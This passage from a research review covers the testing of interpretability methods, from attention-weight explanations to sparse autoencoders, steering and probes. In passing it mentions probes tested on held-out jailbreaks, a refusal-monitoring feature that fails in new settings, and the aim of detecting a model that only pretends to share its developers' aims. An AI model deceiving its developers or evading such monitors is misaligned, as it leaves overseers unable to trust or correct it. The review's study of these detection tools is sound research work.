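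Neither condition held consistently for models with a recurrent network, which reads the text in order. Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with gradients using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For the recurrent models, the average correlation was about 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on telling hockey messages from baseball messages. For simpler models that process each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both tasks.

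For the second condition, Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own but gave nearly the same output. In one negative film review, the model's attention was on the word "waste". They moved it to other words, including "was", and the output stayed at 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Randomly shuffling this review's weights typically changed the output by 0.006.

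The formula helps explain this. A recurrent network mixes information from neighbouring words into each h_t, so many words in a bad review may carry the same negative signal. If every h_t points to "negative", so does any weighted average of them.

#### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace six months later in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, after training, without changing the part of the model that computes them, so no trained model had produced the alternative weights. For a review of 179 words, the search could also adjust 179 weights to keep a single output the same.

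Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention. In classifying news by topic, giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960. Changing the weights on such a task reveals little about whether attention can explain a model's predictions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to make similar predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the originals. Such models existed, but their weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found. To test whether the alternative weights were equally informative, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave several sets of weights to a simple model that looks at each word in isolation. The table shows its F1 scores on two medical tasks and two sets of film reviews.

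| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST reviews | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weight for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were clearly more useful than the alternatives on three of the four tasks, so they seem to contain information about which words matter. On the anemia task, the alternatives were just as useful, which supports Jain and Wallace.

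#### Two definitions of explanation

The two teams reported few conflicting measurements. Jain and Wallace require an explanation to identify what was responsible for the answer. "Waste" and "was" can't both have been responsible, so if the model gives the same answer whichever word the weighting favors, neither weighting explains it. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". In their view, a model can have several valid explanations, and finding another doesn't discredit the first. More experiments on the same models could not settle whether an explanation has to be unique.

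*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argued that both teams in the dispute wanted to know which words mattered most to a prediction, and that saliency methods were the obvious choice because they were designed for that purpose. Saliency methods are themselves disputed, however. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) used human studies to test whether showing people attention increased their trust in the model and reliance on it. They considered only tasks where attention agrees well with other importance measures, and concluded that it can't serve as an explanation even for those tasks. But people can trust a false explanation or distrust a true one, so these experiments don't measure faithfulness.

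Researchers have established that attention weights in these recurrent models often disagree with other importance measures, but the broader question of whether attention explains models remains open. The 2023 survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* considered the debate unlikely to end soon. Jain and Wallace trace explicit claims that attention explains models back to at least 2016, so the first systematic challenge came more than two years after such claims appeared.

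### An impossibility theorem for feature attribution

Saliency maps are a case of feature attribution, which gives every part of an input a score for its influence on the output. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 71% of respondents had used some form of it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of these methods can be no better than guessing at some common questions. The theorem has three main assumptions:

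- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline (or its average output over several baselines).
- **Linearity.** If the model simply adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- **A rich class of models.** The model's output can rise and fall freely between the baseline and the input, as a neural network's can.

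Integrated gradients and SHAP both have the first two properties. SHAP is a popular method that averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

Two hypothetical models, A and B, each have a single feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Model A returns its input unchanged. Model B's output rises from 0 to 2 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily to 1 as the feature reaches 1. Both models return 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness the feature's score is 1 in both.

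Suppose a user wants to know whether increasing the feature slightly would raise the output. It would for model A but not for model B. The user sees the same score for both, so any rule for interpreting the score gives the same answer for both. If the rule answers "yes" with probability p, it is right about model A with probability p and about model B with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the user ignored the score and tossed a coin. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

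This is a worst-case result, like the hardness results for verifying robustness. It doesn't show how often trained networks behave like model B, and integrated gradients may be informative about many of them. The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and it gives the right answer for both models here. A user can also answer the question without an attribution method by increasing the feature to 1.01 and running the models again. Model A returns 1.01, and model B returns 0.98 if its output keeps falling at the same rate. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question and then testing the model directly.

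The theorem appeared in December 2022, almost six years after integrated gradients. It refutes a common interpretation of the scores, not the formula used to compute them. Bilodeau and colleagues could refute that interpretation only because they had turned a vague claim about "importance" into a precise question with a right answer.

### Sparse autoencoders on random models

Much recent work tries to explain what happens inside language models. When such a model reads a word, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and a single number in the list often responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that splits a layer's activity into candidate features that may be easier to interpret. It turns N activations x into a longer list h of M numbers, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from h. Training typically minimises

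‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|h_i|,

where x̂ is the rebuilt list and λ sets how strongly the training favours zeros. Each of the M numbers is a candidate feature. If one is active mainly in passages about courts, for example, researchers might label it "legal language".

A model can have too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers often use language models instead. One model writes a description of a feature from texts that activate it. Another uses the description to predict which other texts activate the feature, and the share of correct predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

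Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea behind the randomization test to this procedure in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which cannot produce meaningful text. In many settings, the features scored about as well as those from trained models. The paper appeared roughly 16 months after the first preprints that applied sparse autoencoders to language models.

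As with the edge detector, the structure can come from the input. The word "Paris" appears in few sentences, and even random layers produce a different pattern of activity for it than for other words. A feature that responds to "Paris" is easy to describe and scores well, even though the model has learned nothing about the city.

Features from trained models may still be meaningful. A trained model may have features for broader ideas that a random model lacks, and an average score can hide the difference. In a revised version of their paper, Heap and colleagues directed their criticism mainly at the scores. They still consider the scores useful, but insufficient to show that a feature reflects something the model has learned. They recommend routinely comparing trained models with random ones and measuring how abstract the features are.

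In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized part of the autoencoder and left the language model intact. Autoencoders with some components fixed at random values came close to fully trained ones on interpretability scores, and in using their features to detect properties of a text or edit the model's behaviour. Training the other components may have made up for some of the randomness. Even so, good results on these measures are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

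Other checks test stability. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features if their starting weights differ. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature for refusing requests that researchers had found in chat data, but that did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text. A developer who relied on such a feature to monitor refusals could miss them in another setting.

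### Falsifiability, reproducibility and prediction

Lee and colleagues propose three standards for explanation claims. A claim is falsifiable if a test could in principle prove it wrong. It is reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism in repeated runs and under small changes to the conditions. It is predictive if researchers can use it to predict correctly what the model will do with unfamiliar inputs.

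They illustrate the standards with a model that translates between English and Spanish, where the word for "the" depends on gender. Suppose every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active for these people could represent "doctor" or "male", and both explanations fit the training data equally well. The model infers gender from profession, which would be a bias, only if the neuron represents "doctor". Only a new case, such as a sentence about a female doctor, can distinguish the two explanations, and they have to make different predictions about it beforehand.

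Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods, including concept bottleneck models and probing. Concept bottleneck models must base their answers on concepts that experts chose in advance. In probing, researchers train a small classifier to read a property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a model's activations.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
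| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four meets all three standards. The ratings are Lee and colleagues' own judgements, made without a published scoring procedure, so other researchers might rate the four differently. For example, Lee and colleagues rate attention as not falsifiable, but Jain and Wallace stated two conditions that attention could have met and showed that it often failed them, which arguably made at least one version of the claim falsifiable. Lee and colleagues could reply that most people who display attention weights never commit to those conditions.

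## Explanation claims tested against known answers and practical tasks

Randomization tests can identify explanation methods that ignore the model, but they can't show that the remaining methods are right, which requires knowing the answer in advance. Some researchers plant a rule in a model and check whether an explanation method helps find it. Others leave the model unchanged and check whether the method outperforms simpler ones at a practical task, such as detecting harmful requests. Both approaches produce a numerical result that critics can dispute.

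### Planting a rule in a model

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small language models to follow rules that the team had chosen. They made each model as follows:

1. Draw a random decision tree that uses one to four of ten named fields. In a scenario about buying cars, a tree might recommend a new car if it costs less than $50,000 and a used car if it costs more. The rules don't have to be sensible.
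2. Train Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on 100,000 examples that follow the tree, worded in about 1,000 different ways.
3. Keep the model if it follows the tree on more than 95% of new examples, in a wording that it never saw in training.

The rule is then in the model's weights rather than its prompt, so nobody can succeed by reading it in the input. The team knows exactly which fields the answer depends on and what the thresholds are.

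Zhong and colleagues also controlled the reasons each model gave for its answers. If a model will reveal its rule when asked, a tool that examines its internals may seem useful even though asking the model would have worked as well. They trained a third of the models to give the true reason after each answer, and another third to give a confident reason based on a different rule that shared no fields with the true one. The rest learned to answer without giving reasons.

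The team proved a limit on what any tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2).

Here I is the information (in nats) about the model's next answer that the tool's output adds to what the investigator can already work out from the examples, the model's explanation and the new input. If the model's explanation of its rule is true and complete, I is close to zero and no tool can help much.

In the test, a language model receives ten random inputs with the trained model's answers and, in most cases, one extra piece of information, such as a tool's output. It then writes down its guess at the rule. Another language model applies that guess to 90 more inputs, and the score is the share of the trained model's answers it predicts correctly. The table gives averages for 240 models in each column, with 90% confidence intervals of about two points either way.

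| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient for each field | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| None, but a program searches decision trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

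Asking the models worked best when they explained themselves truthfully. Otherwise the best tool was relevance patching, which changes the backward pass to estimate how much each part of the input contributed. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which maps how internal features influence one another, did not reliably improve on the ten examples alone.

Even relevance patching gives only a modest gain. The program in the last row samples decision trees that fit the ten examples and takes a majority vote, without using the model's internals. On models with misleading explanations, it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. It had the advantage of assuming the rule was a tree, so knowing what kind of rule to expect helped about as much as the best information about the model's internals.

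For models that gave no explanation, relevance patching scored 78.4% at identifying the fields, compared with 61.6% for the examples alone. The score runs from 0 to 100% and penalises both missed and wrongly named fields. Much of this advantage disappeared in the predictions, because an investigator who knows the right fields still has to find the thresholds. On rules with four fields, every method predicted only 57% to 61% of answers correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching led by about ten points on models that gave no explanation or a misleading one.

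Zhong and colleagues also examined why most tools failed. In the car scenario, whether a field was in the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores and 19% for the plain gradient, but at most 2.3% for the other tools they analysed. One of those, the logit lens, converts a model's intermediate activity into predicted words. Its scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, whether or not the model used it.

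### Removing parts of an input or a model

A planted rule gives the right answer for a whole model. To score a heat map, researchers need the right answer for a single input. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, obtain it from artificial data with removable parts. They build on FunnyBirds, an earlier set of computer-generated birds assembled from beaks, wings and other parts. The importance of part j is

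g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j),

where f is the model's score for a class. If the score is 0.9 for the complete bird and 0.3 without its wings, the wings have an importance of 0.6. Because the images are synthetic, the researchers can remove the wings cleanly, which avoids the old argument over whether a grey patch caused the change.

They extended the method to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and reported significant limitations in nine widely used explanation methods. They also cited a review that counted more than 400 measures of explanation quality, and other studies that found many common measures unreliable.

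The known answer still depends on how importance is defined. Suppose a model recognises a bird if it sees either the beak or the wings. Removing only one of them changes nothing, so each gets an importance of zero, even though the model would fail to recognise the bird if both were removed. A method that gave each part half the credit would score badly against this answer, yet many people would prefer its explanation. The choice of formula is a convention, much like the choice of which changes count in a threat model.

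Researchers can also intervene inside the model. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) provides standard tasks for comparing methods that search for circuits, which are sets of internal components that together are supposed to produce some behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the benchmark combines scores for how well each method finds the components that matter causally.

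One common score of this type comes from copying a circuit's activity from one input into the model's run on another:

recovery = (output after copying − original output) / (target output − original output).

Suppose the model gives an answer a score of 0.2 on the first input and 0.8 on the second. If copying the circuit raises the first score to 0.65, recovery is 0.75, so the circuit accounts for most of the difference. If copying raises it to 0.9 instead, recovery is 1.17, which is hard to interpret as a share. Barez and colleagues note that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically account for 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. A benchmark can rank two circuits on this basis, but it doesn't determine how much a correct explanation may leave out.

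### Steering a model's output

Researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders would also be useful for steering, which means changing a model's internal activity to push its output toward a chosen concept. If a feature seems to represent baseball, increasing its activation should make the model write about baseball.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared this with simpler methods on two sizes of Gemma 2, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. They took the concepts from the published labels of the autoencoders' own features, which should have favoured the autoencoders. One of the simpler methods, difference in means, needs only a set of texts with the concept and a set without it:

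w = average activity with the concept − average activity without it.

Adding a multiple of w to the model's activity then steers it.

A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for using the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and reading fluently (r). The overall score was their harmonic mean, 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/r). Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. Wu and colleagues also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text, using AUC, the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it. Random guessing would give 0.5.

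| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | Not applicable | 0.914 |

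Counting words, which doesn't involve the model, detected concepts far better than the autoencoder features did. Choosing features using labelled texts nearly closed the detection gap but didn't improve steering. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor automatic labels partly caused the features' weak results, and suggested repeating the test with better ones.

Sixteen months later, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features with the tags that Stack Exchange users had attached to their posts, so a feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They kept up to 50 of the best matches and scored them with AxBench's rating system. On several forums, steering scored close to LoRA, though still below prompting.

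This partly corrects the 2025 result. AxBench measured how well autoencoders handle a long list of concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen tested the features whose meaning was clearest. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler. The pair found cases where the judge gave a response zero for the concept although it was plainly on topic, so the ratings contain errors. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and see its main value in research, where a successful intervention is evidence that a feature's label is right.

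### Reading information from a model

In October 2024, a team at Anthropic reported that probes built on sparse autoencoder features slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (February 2025). They expected features to help most when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features is less likely to learn accidental patterns.

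One study tested whether an autoencoder probe helps someone who already has five standard methods and picks whichever does best on validation data. With plentiful data, the probe was the best choice on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding it to the options slightly lowered average performance on separate test data. Adding it brought no average improvement with scarce or unbalanced data either. With wrongly labelled data, the probe had no advantage over the one standard method it was directly compared with.

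Kantamneni and colleagues then looked for the source of the Anthropic result. In their own tests, the probes used the model's activity only at the last token, and the autoencoder probe beat the ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. When the autoencoder probe could use the whole text, as in the Anthropic study, it won on 19.6% of a sample of 60 datasets. When the ordinary probes could use the whole text too, with a better way of combining the tokens, it won on only 8.7%, so most of its apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline. The Anthropic team had used a single dataset that Kantamneni and colleagues could not obtain, so the original figure may still be right for that dataset.

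The critics also corrected their own earlier results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, describes the study's results as substantially more negative than those the same team posted a few months earlier.

A good score can hide the limits of an explanation. A feature automatically labelled "mentions of living rooms" recognised the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase at all. The feature was closer to a detector for two English words than for the concept its label suggested.

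### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried sparse autoencoders on a safety problem. They trained probes to recognise requests with harmful intent, then tested them on different datasets and on jailbreaks kept out of the training data. They expected a probe based on a few features to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

Instead, an ordinary linear probe did better, with an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. No single autoencoder feature could even fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

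Part of the reason was that the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity lost information. On the unfamiliar requests, a linear probe trained on the reconstruction had an AUC 0.048 lower than one trained on the original activity. The team did less work on improving sparse autoencoders after this and speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

Smith and colleagues still recommend autoencoders for exploring datasets and investigating puzzling behaviour in models. While preparing their data, they noticed a feature that responded to question marks, and discovered that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this false clue and others like it, which probably helped the linear probe too, since it might otherwise have learned them. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in their own datasets by checking which texts most strongly activated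 an ordinary probe.

### Lag for sparse autoencoder claims

The first preprints applying sparse autoencoders to language models date from September 2023. The table shows the lag for more specific claims, including the negative result in AxBench, which was itself challenged.

| Claim | First version | First contrary evidence | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features offer a good way to steer models | Mid-2024 | AxBench, January 2025 | About 7 months |
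| Feature probes beat ordinary probes | October 2024 | Kantamneni and colleagues, February 2025 | 4 months |
| Features steer much worse than simple methods | January 2025 | Arad and colleagues, May 2025 | 4 months |

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued that autoencoders are good for steering if you select the right features, and Jørgensen and Hansen added their evidence a year later. The table has no row for harmful intent because Smith and colleagues tested their own expectation rather than a published claim.

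These lags are much shorter than the 13 to 40 months for saliency maps, and similar to those for many defenses. But the evidence is weaker than a successful attack on a defense. AxBench challenged the hope that steering with features would be a competitive way to control a model, but it doesn't contradict the 2024 work showing that features could change a model's output. The October 2024 claim was the easiest to challenge because it already compared two numbers.

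A shared score can explain only part of the speed of correction. AUC was a standard measure long before sparse autoencoders, and AxBench was not available as a benchmark until it was published. Access to models and autoencoders probably mattered more. The best-known steering work of 2024 used Claude 3 Sonnet, whose weights are not public. In August 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of autoencoders for its open Gemma models, and both AxBench and the probing study used it within about six months. Even with a public benchmark, open code and open models, the dispute about steering was still going on in May 2026.

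As with defenses, a few people did much of the checking. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda took part in both the probing study and the Google DeepMind work, and the DeepMind team had itself released Gemma Scope. Developers seldom broke their own defenses, so this self-checking counts in the interpretability researchers' favour.

### Objections to the scores

A planted rule may not resemble anything that a model learns by itself. Zhong and colleagues accept this but argue that their setting, with a short rule and clearly named fields, is easier than a real investigation, so a tool that fails there is unlikely to succeed on a harder problem. This argument supports conclusions from a tool's failure but not from its success. It is also weaker for sparse autoencoders than for the other tools, because the Gemma Scope autoencoders were trained on ordinary Gemma models without a planted rule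 and may lack the relevant features. Smith and colleagues found that further training on suitable data helped.

The planted rule also doesn't show how the network computes its answers. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that their models contain anything like an explicit tree. They know which fields an answer depends on, so they can refute an explanation that names the wrong fields, but they have no known answer for the steps the network takes from those fields to its output.

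Another objection is that a method can score well on a task even when its explanation is wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues report a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". One remedy is to score the explanation separately from the prediction, as Zhong and colleagues did with the fields. Smith and colleagues instead doubt that a model has one true set of concepts to find, and would accept an imperfect understanding that helped people do something useful, such as detecting a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. This is a reasonable goal, but it leaves faithfulness unmeasured.

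A low score is also ambiguous. Smith and colleagues point out that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the concepts a model uses, in which case even a perfect autoencoder could score lower than a linear probe. A successful attack on a classifier doesn't have this ambiguity, because the developers claimed accuracy and the attack lowers it.

Developers may also tune their methods to a benchmark, as some defenses came to exploit the fixed goals of AutoAttack. Zhong and colleagues tested for this by having an AI agent improve an investigator for their benchmark. The agent tried 78 versions in about 25 hours, for about $600, using only car-buying models that gave no explanations. The final version was 82.7% accurate on those models, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching. It also scored higher on the other scenarios (80.6% against 79.2%) and on models with misleading explanations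 (79.5% against 78.7%). The gains were small and mostly within the margin of error, but they carried over to some extent to models the agent had not used, so there was little sign of harmful tuning.

Benchmark designers can also draw new rules for every test so no one can memorise the answers. A method could still become specialised in short rules about named fields. Critics would then have to show that it fails on a different task and persuade others that the new task matters more. Yu and colleagues had an easier job with the dummy-class defense, because they could lower its accuracy within the original perturbation budget.

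### Agreement on standards in late 2026

Barez and colleagues report that the field still has no widely accepted evaluation standards. Researchers judge sparse autoencoders by how accurately they rebuild a model's activity, circuits by how much behaviour they recover, and steering by how much it changes the output, although people use all three to control models. Many papers also show only favourable examples or leave out simple baselines.

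In their survey, Barez and colleagues propose judging every method on five qualities: whether its importance scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour it explains, whether its results are stable, whether the components it identifies cause the behaviour, and whether people can use the explanation. They concede that other measures would be equally defensible, that any pass mark may be arbitrary, and that testing all five could take too many resources for large studies.

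They also leave open whether explanations of a model's mechanism have an objective ground truth. Several descriptions, at different levels of detail, can fit the same behaviour and the same intervention results. The earlier dispute over attention weights depended on the same question.
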